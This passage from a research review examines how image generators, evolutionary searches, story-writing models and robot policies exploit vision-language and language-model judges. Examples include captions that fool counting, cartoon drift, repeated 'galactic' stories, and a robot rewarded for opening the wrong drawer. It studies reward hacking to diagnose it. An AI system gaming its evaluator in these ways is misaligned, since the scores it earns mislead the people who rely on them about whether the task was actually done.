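| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every row. In the HPS runs, it also lowered the aesthetic rating given by GPT-4o, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small generator and from 0.653 to 0.582 for the large one. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour.

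The columns without ArtifactReward show less damage than the paper's description of the faults suggests. Training on any of the judges made the small generator's pictures more realistic, perhaps because they started out so poor. Only the large generator's pictures became less realistic, and only when it trained on HPS or the detector alone. These ratings can't replace human ones, because GPT-4o is also a vision-language model and may overlook some of the same faults. ArtifactReward also preferred the faulty picture in 39 pairs, so it still makes errors that longer training could exploit.

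Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked its scores from three other judges. CLIP matters here because ASAL uses it. The table shows each score's percentage change since the start of training.

| Training step | CLIP (optimised) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
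| 200 | +3.40 | +0.26 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | +4.45 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
| 400 | +7.27 | +6.16 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

For the first 200 steps, CLIP's score rose while the others barely fell. In the last hundred, it gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. HP and ICT predict which of two pictures people prefer about equally well (both 88 per cent, against 60 for CLIP), yet they lead to different conclusions about whether this training helped. Like CLIP, ICT mainly measures how well a picture matches its text, so checking with ICT alone would have revealed no problem.

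Ba and colleagues rightly point out that training keeps pushing a picture's score up after it has reached the best its prompt allows without exploiting the judges. They blame such failures partly on training every prompt towards the same maximum score, even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. But in the formula they criticise, this maximum is a constant from which the scores are subtracted, so it doesn't change the direction of training. Their method generates a set of pictures for each prompt, keeps those that no other picture beats across all the judges, and then trains towards the scores of those pictures. People preferred its pictures in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons.

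Another remedy changes how the judge scores each picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces a picture's score with an estimate of the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it, and makes small changes to the judge's weights. Training on the ordinary HPS score raised that score, but other measures and visual quality fell. Training on the altered score improved all the measures. This remedy should work best against exploits that depend on exact pixel values. It would probably do little about the turtles, because a caption stays legible after small pixel changes.

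### When the judge has favourites

Some features raise a judge's score whether or not the prompt asks for them. Black and colleagues also trained their generator to score highly on a predictor of aesthetic quality, built on CLIP from 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, and training changed the generator's animals from naturalistic images to artistic drawings.

The generator trained with a score based on LLaVA's descriptions also began to produce more cartoon-like pictures, although the score didn't measure style. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because cartoons of animals doing human activities are more common than photographs of them, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the shift towards cartoons may have raised the score without making the pictures match their prompts any better.

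In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (February 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues reported a similar drift with a different kind of judge. They built it from an image generator's network, not a vision-language model, and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. It agreed with people on 71.5 per cent of test comparisons, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best vision-language judge they tested. When they used it to train a generator, its score at first rose along with PickScore, a separate judge not used in the training. Later, PickScore stalled or fell. By step 780, people appeared in scenes whose prompts didn't mention them, and pictures drifted towards anime or illustration unless the prompt asked for realism.

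Liu and colleagues noticed that their judge gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. It may have learned this correctly from the human comparisons, if people slightly prefer such pictures on average. But training the generator on these scores applies the preference to every prompt, even one for an empty building on a hill. This is a proxy failure if the user wanted the empty building, but may not be if they wanted any attractive picture. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and other restraints delayed the drift.

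### Leaving the range of natural images

Han, Liao and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They assume that natural images occupy a thin region, or *manifold*, in the space of all possible pixel values, like a curved sheet hanging in a room. Moving along the sheet turns one natural image into another, while moving off it produces an image that doesn't look natural. Ordinary training teaches a generator to produce images on the sheet. Further training on preferences is supposed to move those images to a better part of the sheet, but it can also push them off it.

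Their main example is FlowDPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse pictures. In simplified form, it minimises:

error in reproducing the better picture − error in reproducing the worse picture

The generator can reduce this by getting better at the first picture or by getting worse at the second. There are many ways to get worse, and most of them lead off the sheet. Han and colleagues also prove that if a training step moves a picture even partly at right angles to the sheet, a small enough step takes the picture off the sheet. The theorem doesn't establish how far from the sheet the picture ends up or whether anyone would see the difference.

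They tested the idea on points in three-dimensional space, where the "natural" points lie on a surface with two bumps and a dip, and the preferred points lie on the bumps. At its loosest setting, FlowDPO placed 92 per cent of points within the horizontal range of the bumps, but none of them lay on the surface. A tighter setting kept 88 per cent on the surface but put only 43 per cent in the preferred range. Their method, ThermoDPO, adds a term that penalises errors in reproducing the better example. Its practical version scored about 92 per cent on both measures. Training only on preferred examples put 94 per cent in the preferred range and 88 per cent on the surface. With ten times as many steps, those figures rose to 97.5 and 96.5 per cent.

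For real pictures, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 1,000 pairs, chosen by whether a text-reading program could find the requested words in the picture. This judge is not a vision-language model, and it ignores everything except text. The table shows the text score and three measures that were not used in training.

| Training | Text (optimised) | GenEval (objects) | HPSv3 (preference) | UniReward (preference and quality) |
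|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Better pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved the text score but worsened every other measure. That result depends on guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers each picture. With lower guidance, FlowDPO scored 7.18 on HPSv3, against 5.38 for the untrained generator at the same setting. ThermoDPO has the best average improvement in the table, 16.0 per cent against 13.1 per cent for training on better pictures only, but that average includes the text score, which was the one being optimised. The simpler method does better on all three of the other measures.

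In Han and colleagues' paper, one author also compared pictures by eye for 30 prompts, making each comparison once and rating text accuracy and visual quality separately. The author generally preferred ThermoDPO's pictures for visual quality and found their text competitive with the alternatives. This agrees with the scores against FlowDPO, but one author's judgement of 30 prompts adds little independent evidence.

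The paper's subtitle calls manifold drift "a root cause of reward hacking". Drift fits the distorted limbs and unnatural colours well, and also the evolved fooling images, which score well without resembling photographs. It explains the other failures less well. Captions, cartoons and people all appear in ordinary pictures, so a generator can add them without drifting away from natural images. Keeping a generator close to natural images would probably not have stopped it from labelling eight turtles as six.

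### What carries over to simulations

An image generator can put letters or texture anywhere in a picture, while a simulation has to produce them through its rules. A search over Boids or Particle Life is therefore unlikely to exploit the judge with written text, but a search over neural cellular automata, which are more expressive, more plausibly could. Running a text detector on the winning frames would be an easy way to check for this.

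Faults that the judge misses are a greater concern because they don't require precise control of the picture. ArtifactReward would be of little use here because it assesses realism, and no frame of Particle Life looks realistic. But its method needs only about 200 labelled pictures, and a researcher could label that many frames from earlier searches as convincing or unconvincing. Combining judges would help only if they detect different faults, and judges given only the same final frame all miss what happened before it.

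A judge's bias toward certain colours could also affect a search that controls colour, as ASAL's searches do in Lenia and neural cellular automata. Drawing every candidate in the same fixed colours would prevent this, but the search would lose any useful information that colour carries.

A search for simulations can't leave the range of its substrate, so it has no close equivalent to manifold drift, although the substrate's frames may be unlike CLIP's training pictures from the start. Training on good examples worked well for Han and colleagues, but someone searching for the first convincing caterpillar has no such examples.

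Training an image generator can go wrong after fewer scored candidates than an artificial life search uses. When Black and colleagues trained on a different preference judge with four prompts, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. The caterpillar search scored 160,000 candidates. The comparison is rough because the image training adjusted millions of weights, while the caterpillar search adjusted 42 numbers.

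Having to act within physical rules doesn't prevent proxy failure either. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a robot assembly task using a vision-language model's verdicts. The policy's score rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

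## Subjective targets: texts and creatures evolved to please a model

Whether a creature is adorable or a story is good depends on how people react to it, so a result fails when it scores well but people don't find it adorable or good. Nobody can measure these qualities the way they can count the turtles in a picture, where a generator has failed if it draws eight and the prompt specifies six. People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

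Suppose that for every pair of creatures, three-quarters of people prefer the same one. Two people picked at random then agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of pairs, so a judge with that agreement rate predicts a person's choice as well as another person would. Even the best possible judge, which always sides with the majority, agrees with an individual person on only 75 per cent. If people always agreed with each other, a rate of 62.5 per cent would mean that the judge was wrong more than a third of the time.

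*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, with a record of which story in each pair people preferred. The best general-purpose language model tested picked the preferred story in 73 per cent of pairs, and judges trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78 per cent. None of these stories was written to please a model judge. Nearly all the evidence on searches that optimise for a model judge's approval comes from texts, along with one small study of simulated creatures.

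### An archive of stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an early attempt to evolve texts with a language model as the judge. The program kept an archive divided into 20 bins. For short stories about a spy and a politician, the bins ranged from romance to horror in some runs and from happy to tragic endings in others. A third set of runs evolved opinions about eating vegetables, from negative to positive.

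In each of 2,000 rounds, the program put a few existing texts into a prompt, and a language model wrote a new, similar one. A second model was then asked whether the new text was good or on topic, and the score came from the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Its answer to another question determined the text's bin. The new text entered the archive if its bin was empty or if it outscored the text already there. A tragic story therefore competed only with stories that were about equally tragic, and a high-scoring romance could not displace stories in other bins.

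Six people then rated 140 of the resulting texts from 1 to 5, with two raters per text, without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings rose with the model's score over most of its range, but between 0.995 and 1 the score had no relation to the ratings. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the score without improving the text.

Rater noise could explain part of this. The two raters differed by 0.9 points on average, which can hide a small but real difference in quality, especially among texts with nearly identical scores. But the researchers had chosen their ranges so that each held a similar number of texts. A range only 0.005 wide therefore held about as many texts as much wider ones, so many of the search's winners were in the region where the score had stopped being useful.

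### Why a fault at the top is the worst kind

A judge with this fault can do well in an ordinary test, because most ordinary texts score below 0.995. But a search keeps only the highest-scoring texts. If one text in 100 scored above 0.995, a bin that received 100 random texts would have a 63 per cent chance of keeping one that did. Evolution should find one sooner, because it builds new texts from high-scoring ones.

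After that, a new text still has to outscore the one it replaces, but a higher score no longer indicates a better text. A story that scores 0.999 can displace a better one that scored 0.996. The remaining rounds are wasted or, worse, favour whatever phrasing misleads the judge. A simple remedy would be to treat all scores above 0.995 as ties and let a person choose among the tied texts.

Other results from the same study also suggest that optimising harder for the score did not always help. The table compares three ways of producing texts. The last column combines people's quality ratings with the range of categories they recognised in each set, so a set of good but similar stories gets a low value.

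| Method | Average human rating | Human-rated quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no evolution | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Evolution for score alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Evolution with an archive | 3.90 | 0.772 |

With the fixed prompt, the model wrote every text from the same three hand-written examples, and the judge's score was used only to pick the best text for each bin. People rated these texts highest. Evolution for score alone used the 100 highest-scoring texts so far as examples for new ones, and people rated its texts lowest of the three methods. Each average covers only 15 texts, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

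The starting texts also mattered. Searches that began with texts written from a bare instruction reached total judge scores comparable to those of searches that began with hand-written examples, but people rated the resulting texts 2.2 on average, against 3.9 for searches with examples. The researchers again suspect that evolution had drifted towards odd texts that scored well with the judge. Good examples seem to have kept the search near texts that the judge could assess.

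Some runs on the vegetable opinions used a cruder judge, which did worse. It scored each text by how closely the text's embedding matched that of a phrase describing the topic, as in ASAL's prompt searches. The top texts ended up as near-copies of the phrase. In four matched comparisons, people rated this judge's texts between 1.3 and 2.3, and those from the question-answering judge between 1.7 and 4.3. Each rating covers only five texts, but any search that maximises similarity to a phrase could plausibly fail this way.

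The archive also doesn't track qualities that nobody thought to ask about. When the bins ran from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would care about.

The raters in the human study were co-authors and colleagues who rated blind but knew what kind of system the project was about. The 280 ratings were spread over 28 runs, so only a modest number concern the top range, where the model's score stopped tracking the human ratings. The study is good evidence that this happened, but much weaker evidence of how bad the highest-scoring texts were.

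### Newer judges and longer training

More recent language models write better, but they can be poor at ranking each other's stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five language models. People and a language-model judge rated all of them on eleven qualities without knowing who or what had written them. People gave the two groups nearly the same average for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine-written ones, while the judge gave the human stories 4.90 and the machine-written ones 5.00.

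On six of the qualities, including creativity and originality, every machine-written story received a perfect 5. These ratings could not guide a search over such stories because every candidate would tie. Using the probability of the answer, as *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* did, breaks the ties, but differences between nearly certain answers may have little to do with quality.

For the human-written stories, Tutone and colleagues measured how similarly the judge and people ranked them, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity, which means the judge and people agreed on roughly 61 or 62 per cent of pairs of stories, ignoring ties. For surprise it was 0.01, so a search for stories that this model rated as surprising would probably not find stories that surprise readers. Going back to formulas wouldn't solve the problem,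 because a standard one, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested prolonged optimisation against a judge from *LitBench*, which was trained on human preferences between stories. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's weights, rather than evolving the stories themselves, for 200 steps with 512 stories per step. The judge's score kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

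The repetition of "galactic" is a fault only across the collection, and a reader who saw just one of the stories might like it. Sorting the archive by genre would not prevent the repetition, since both the romances and the horror stories could take place in a galactic empire.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent outputs with their scores and looked for faults common among the high-scoring ones. It described such a fault in a sentence or two, for example "Overblown cosmic-scale power creep", and a third model checked later stories for it. Each fault found in a story lowered its score by half a point. With the penalties, the benchmark result peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

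No people rated these stories. The language model used for the benchmark had also written the penalties, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases. A check with two other models found the same pattern on a second task, writing a mental health counsellor's replies, but the paper reports no such check for stories. On the counselling task, the researchers also retrained the original judge with about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the faults. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed, and new training against it led to the exploitation of mostly different faults. Fooling images likewise kept reappearing after most attempts to retrain classifiers on them.

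### Choosing between two creatures

A score from 1 to 5 is a coarse way to compare two wobbling creatures, so some researchers show the model two candidates and ask which is better. The presentation affects the answer. In preliminary tests for *Evolution & Foundation*, which evolved sculptural 3D forms, the researchers gave Google's Gemini up to twelve images and asked for the best. Even when they shuffled the images, Gemini tended to choose the earliest ones. The bias persisted with any number of images above two, so they used pairs.

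Each generation had 16 forms in eight pairs, and each winner survived and produced one mutated copy. The researchers searched over 200 generations for a chicken, a fly's head or a diatom (a microscopic alga with a glassy shell). Searches for diatoms often got stuck on spiky balls like sea urchins, and other searches got stuck on tight spirals like ammonites, which never grew legs or heads. To add variety, the researchers let a formula that rewarded visible detail decide two of the eight pairs in every twentieth generation, but searches still got stuck on these shapes.

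These searches may have got stuck because the judge favoured sea urchins too much, or because no single mutation made a sea urchin look more like a diatom. Only the first explanation would be proxy failure. The study has no human ratings that could help decide between them, and its accounts of how the forms developed draw on summaries that Gemini wrote about its own choices.

*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* includes a comparison with people. Its creatures move in Evolution Gym, a physics simulator for soft robots. Each creature is built on a seven-by-seven grid of squares, which can be empty, rigid, soft, or able to stretch and shrink in a regular rhythm. Evolution can change each square's type and the timing of its rhythm.

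The judge was a compressed version of Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters. It received two rows of four still frames, one row per creature, with every body the same red. It was prompted to describe the shapes and how they changed, define a term such as "adorably", and say which row moved more adorably. The program then swapped the rows and repeated the prompt. It accepted the choice only if the model picked the same creature both times, because a model that always answers "top" would otherwise seem to prefer one creature.

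Each run evolved a population of 30 creatures for 50 generations, with five runs for each of five terms: "adorably", "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" and "motionlessly". For each parent, the program drew two creatures at random and used the winner. Each run therefore involved 1,500 choices, and each choice required at least two answers from the model.

Under random selection, two creatures in the final population differed at about 34 places in their genetic code on average. When the model chose, the average was below 20 for every term, so its preferences were consistent enough to steer evolution. When the model compared creatures from the first and last generations, it chose the last generation more often for every term. For "adorably" and "solemnly", however, its answer depended on the order of the rows about as often as it favoured the last generation.

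As with CLIP's scores for the caterpillars, the same judge guided the search and measured its success, so the comparison can't show that the creatures became more adorable. A judge that always picked the creature with more red pixels would pass both tests.

### Where people chose differently

To compare the model with people, the researchers recruited nine students, three for each of three terms. Each student judged 30 first-generation pairs that the model had also judged. The table shows how often the students chose the same creature as the model.

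| Term | First student | Second student | Third student | All 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Weirdly | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| Solemnly | 50.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% |

Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement on average. If the 90 pairs for a term were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90), or about 5.3 percentage points. Agreement for "adorably" is then 1.3 standard errors below chance and for "solemnly" 1.1 above, so neither differs clearly from guessing. Agreement for "weirdly" is 2.3 standard errors above chance, which is over the usual threshold of about two.

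Even that result is uncertain. The pairs were not independent, because one student made all 30 choices in a column and the same creatures appeared in several pairs. The three students' figures for "weirdly" also differ by more than chance usually produces. If each student counts as one observation, the average of 62.2 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference from guessing is no longer clear.

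The low figures don't show that the model was a bad judge either. No two students saw the same pairs, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with each other. The researchers mention that students may have disagreed, and that a single student may not have been consistent. The students also worked in Japanese while the model had an English prompt, which may have affected the results. And the creatures in the first generation were random, so in many pairs neither may have looked adorable.

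### Similar creatures from different choices

The students then led evolution themselves for 20 generations, and the researchers found the results broadly similar to the model's. Student-led and model-led runs both produced bodies that opened or spread widely for "weirdly", and nearly square bodies that hardly moved for "solemnly". For "adorably", students favoured creatures that resembled animals or faces, while the model's runs ended with either walking creatures with legs or bouncing blobs.

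Two judges who disagree about many pairs can still end up with similar creatures if they share a small preference. Suppose half the creatures are square, and when a square one meets another shape, the model and the student each independently pick the square one 60 per cent of the time. They agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of those pairs, which would be almost impossible to tell from guessing. But selection by either judge raises the share of square creatures from p to p + 0.2p(1 − p) in each generation, ignoring mutation. The share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation and to about 99 per cent in twenty.

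Evolution can therefore produce good results even when agreement on individual pairs is low. The same arithmetic applies to a slight preference that only the model has. The model's solemn creatures were often hollow, whereas the students preferred dense ones and mentioned the lack of empty space. A bias towards hollow bodies could have been too weak to notice in 30 pairs and still have shaped the whole final population.

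The similarity between the students' creatures and the model's needs a better test. Both sets of runs began with the same populations, which would make the results somewhat alike even if the students and the model had different preferences. The researchers compared the creatures by eye and with a map based on written descriptions by Gemma-3, the model that had also served as judge. They could run random selection from the same starting populations, then ask new people which of the resulting creatures looked most solemn.

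Different terms also led to similar creatures. Those evolved to move "solemnly" and "motionlessly" both tended to be nearly square, though the solemn ones had more soft blocks and the motionless ones more rigid blocks. The model gave a one-word criterion for each choice, and 31 per cent of all the words it used for either term occurred with both, including "regularity" and "continuity". "Weirdly" and "dynamically" also shared words, such as "abruptness", and both led to large movements that looked similar. The researchers conclude that the model breaks a term down into simpler criteria instead of applying it literally.

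That may be true, but the students' solemn creatures also hardly moved. A red shape made of at most 49 blocks, shown in four still frames, has few ways to look solemn other than keeping still. The frames may also fail to show rhythm and changes of speed. The search succeeded if people would accept any stately shape as solemn. The convergence counts as proxy failure if people can tell solemn movement from stillness and the search found only a simpler quality that the judge treated as equivalent, as it may have done.

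### A judge with a checklist

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims for language-model judges in *Evolution without an Oracle*. They propose replacing the whole fitness function with such a judge, so that evolution can optimise any quality that people can describe. They acknowledge that a search could find "exploitative" solutions that cater to the judge's biases. To counter this, they have a model break each request into yes-or-no requirements. For example, the judge checks whether a chart is a scatter plot and has a title, rather than whether it is good. The score is the share of requirements met, and another model uses the judge's comments to decide what to fix.

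On a set of software tasks, this method met 61.9 per cent of the requirements, compared with 39.9 per cent for the best existing system in the comparison. The first candidates, before any evolution, met 48.5 per cent, so three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 3.6 to 1.8 per cent. That difference may be a single task, but it illustrates how the average share of requirements met can rise without more tasks being finished.

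Other results are harder to interpret because the judge that guided evolution also scored them. Its scores rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 for general reasoning tasks and from 46 to 60 out of 100 for charts. Zhao and colleagues show that the judge gives similar scores when they add noise to a chart or randomness to its answers. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and the researchers report no human ratings.

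Their searches also applied very little optimisation pressure. With four candidates and three rounds, a run scored at most 16 candidates, compared with 2,000 for the archive of stories and about 100,000 for the training that ended in "galactic". Exploits could easily have been too rare to appear. I think the study makes a good case for brief searches with clear requirements, but it doesn't show whether longer searches for vaguer qualities would work.

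A checklist also moves the gap, which now lies between the items and the quality they are meant to measure. People would agree on whether a chart has a title. But a checklist for "adorable" might ask for big eyes, short legs and a bouncing walk, and a repulsive creature could have all three. In much the same way, Hintze's simple system met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Baldo and colleagues similarly object that a checklist rewards only what its writers thought to include, so they keep a judge trained on human preferences.

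### Keeping a person in the search

People could do the choosing instead, as visitors to Picbreeder did. In the creature study, each student made 600 choices, 30 in each of 20 generations, and noted the reason for each one. Most found the task interesting but reported that the repeated choices were a burden. They were more tired and less able to concentrate afterwards, and found "solemnly" harder to judge than "adorably". The model did 25 runs, each two and a half times as long as a student's.

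Tired people are also a less reliable target. If a student's choices become careless by the fifteenth generation, they add noise to the selection and to any later comparison with a model. For "adorably" and "weirdly", the students' populations seemed to converge more slowly and less steadily than the model's. Inconsistent choices might explain this, but there were only three runs per term.

People can give feedback less often if their answers train a network that the search can reuse. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two results is more like a third, and use the answers to train a small network that places similar results close together. These positions define the bins of an archive. In a robot arm task where a program simulated the human answers, the final archive scored 56.4 out of 100 when new answers kept arriving during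 the search, and 31.8 when they all came at the start. In a maze task, new answers during the search brought no such gain (22.5 against 23.7).

When Ding and colleagues applied the method to generated images, models made both measurements during the search. A network trained on earlier human judgements replaced the human answers about diversity, and CLIP scored quality. In a blind comparison of the results, 58 per cent of people preferred the varied set and 32 per cent preferred a set chosen for its CLIP scores alone.

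Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, reduce the work in a different way, by having the user set a condition on the final picture, such as how much of it should be dark, instead of rating anything. The program picks a random combination of visual features as a goal, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, alters that run's parameters slightly and tries again. Half the time it considers only earlier runs that met the user's condition. The user can change the condition at any time, and the program then relabels the old runs and continues without losing any. They tested the method on Lenia and on Gray-Scott, a simulation of reacting chemicals.

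Their test required pixels above a tiny brightness to fill between 60 and 70 per cent of the picture. The method met this condition in 19.5 per cent of Lenia runs, against 8.3 per cent for random settings, and in 13.7 per cent of Gray-Scott runs, against 0.7 per cent. Finding each suitable pattern took about four seconds in Lenia and three in Gray-Scott, fast enough for someone to watch and redirect the search.

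Such a condition also creates less pressure towards extremes than a score does. A picture that is 65 per cent full counts as suitable, and the program gains nothing by pushing any quantity further. It then looks for variety among the suitable pictures instead of a single best one. This should make exploits rarer, although a dull picture can meet the condition as easily as an interesting one.

Morel and colleagues used a fixed condition and no real users, so they did not measure whether people found what they wanted or how tiring the search was. They also concede that not every interest can be written as a condition. For example, no range of brightness corresponds to "adorable". For such cases, they suggest that users label examples as inside or outside their interest, which would bring back some of the repeated judgements that tired the students.

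## Simulated robots trained on a visual judge

Simulated robots offer the clearest test of what happens when a search optimises a visual judge's score, because researchers can measure the results without relying on opinion, as they would have to when deciding whether a creature is adorable. When a robot learns in simulation, a foundation model can score camera pictures of its attempts while the simulator tracks the position of every drawer, cube and joint. The judge never receives those positions, so researchers can use them as a reference measure, for example to check whether a drawer is 54 millimetres open. Nearly all the evidence here comes from robot tasks, mostly simulated, and none comes from artificial life.

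Pictures can mislead human judges too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Measuring the positions of the hand and the object would have shown that the hand wasn't holding it, regardless of the camera angle.

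*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to use a vision-language model as a robot's judge. It used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid to kneel and do the splits. The simulator had no test for these poses, so a person rated the results. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) later found, in a video game, that rewarding failures by mistake harmed learning more than failing to reward successes.

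### Two judges built for robots

More recent judges are vision-language models with extra training on robot videos. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward-8B, to score an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the team created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out.

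Across three simulated tasks, judges that scored new videos more accurately tended to train policies with higher success rates (a correlation of 0.83). On a real robot arm, training with rewards from RoboReward-8B raised success at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person gave the rewards. These figures measure only success, so they don't show whether training changed how the robot fails.

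Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that RoboReward often gave its highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and that training then reinforced the mistake. Their own judge, Robometer, was trained on more than a million videos of 21 types of robot and estimates the probability of success at each frame. Its training taught it to give no credit when a video was paired with instructions for a different task. In one test on a real robot, Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, while RoboReward reached 55 per cent.

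### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) tested in *CRITICHACK* whether Robometer had escaped this problem. They instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It was a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer fell short of that and the upper one opened more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator's record of the drawers determined these labels. Robometer received only the instruction and eight camera frames, and its score was the probability of success it estimated at the last frame.

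The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy over 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. Luo and colleagues ran this training five times with Robometer's score as the reward and, as a control, five times with *completion*, the distance the middle drawer had opened in the simulator as a fraction of 54 millimetres. They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds, which fix the chance events in each attempt. The table shows the changes in percentage points, including those from two further experiments.

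| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Only success clearly rose under the simulator's signal. Wrong-object failures changed by 1.6 points, well within the 3.6-point margin of error. Every Robometer run increased these failures by at least 9.2 points, while no completion run increased them by more than 4.1. Three more runs with each reward, on another machine, showed the same separation. The starting policy, task and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

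Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10 points, but about half of that rise came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer, compared with about a quarter of the rise under completion.

Luo and colleagues also traced where the new wrong-object failures came from, using five Robometer runs with a different starting policy and drawer layout. They compared each seed before and after training. Of the failures of other kinds, 302 had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures had become successes. The policy was getting better at opening drawers, and Robometer rewarded it for opening either drawer.

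If opening the wrong drawer is no worse than opening none, the training helped, though less than training on the simulator's signal did. But if the wrong drawer holds something that should stay shut away, the new failures could easily outweigh the new successes. A success rate counts all failures equally, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

### The same habit on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran some of these policies, without further training, on a physical robot arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They tested three training runs per reward, with 40 attempts per run, and gave the starting policy 120 attempts.

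| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the completion policies. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 25, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is not. The rise in success under Robometer is less certain because its interval includes zero. An earlier trial with one Robometer policy found a difference in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. These results show that a habit learned in simulation can carry over to a real cabinet, but not what effect training on the physical robot would have had.

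### How an accurate judge hid the problem

Researchers often trust a judge if it separates successes from failures and if the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure for the first check is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

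But the 424 failures in that sample were of two kinds. In 72 of them the robot opened the wrong drawer, while in most of the other 352 it made little progress. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, the overall figure splits exactly into two parts:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC(successes against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(successes against other failures)

Here λ, the share of failures that involved the wrong object, is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, which is close to chance. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.76.

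Something close to that happened with the second starting policy. Across about 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher than the right one, although the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

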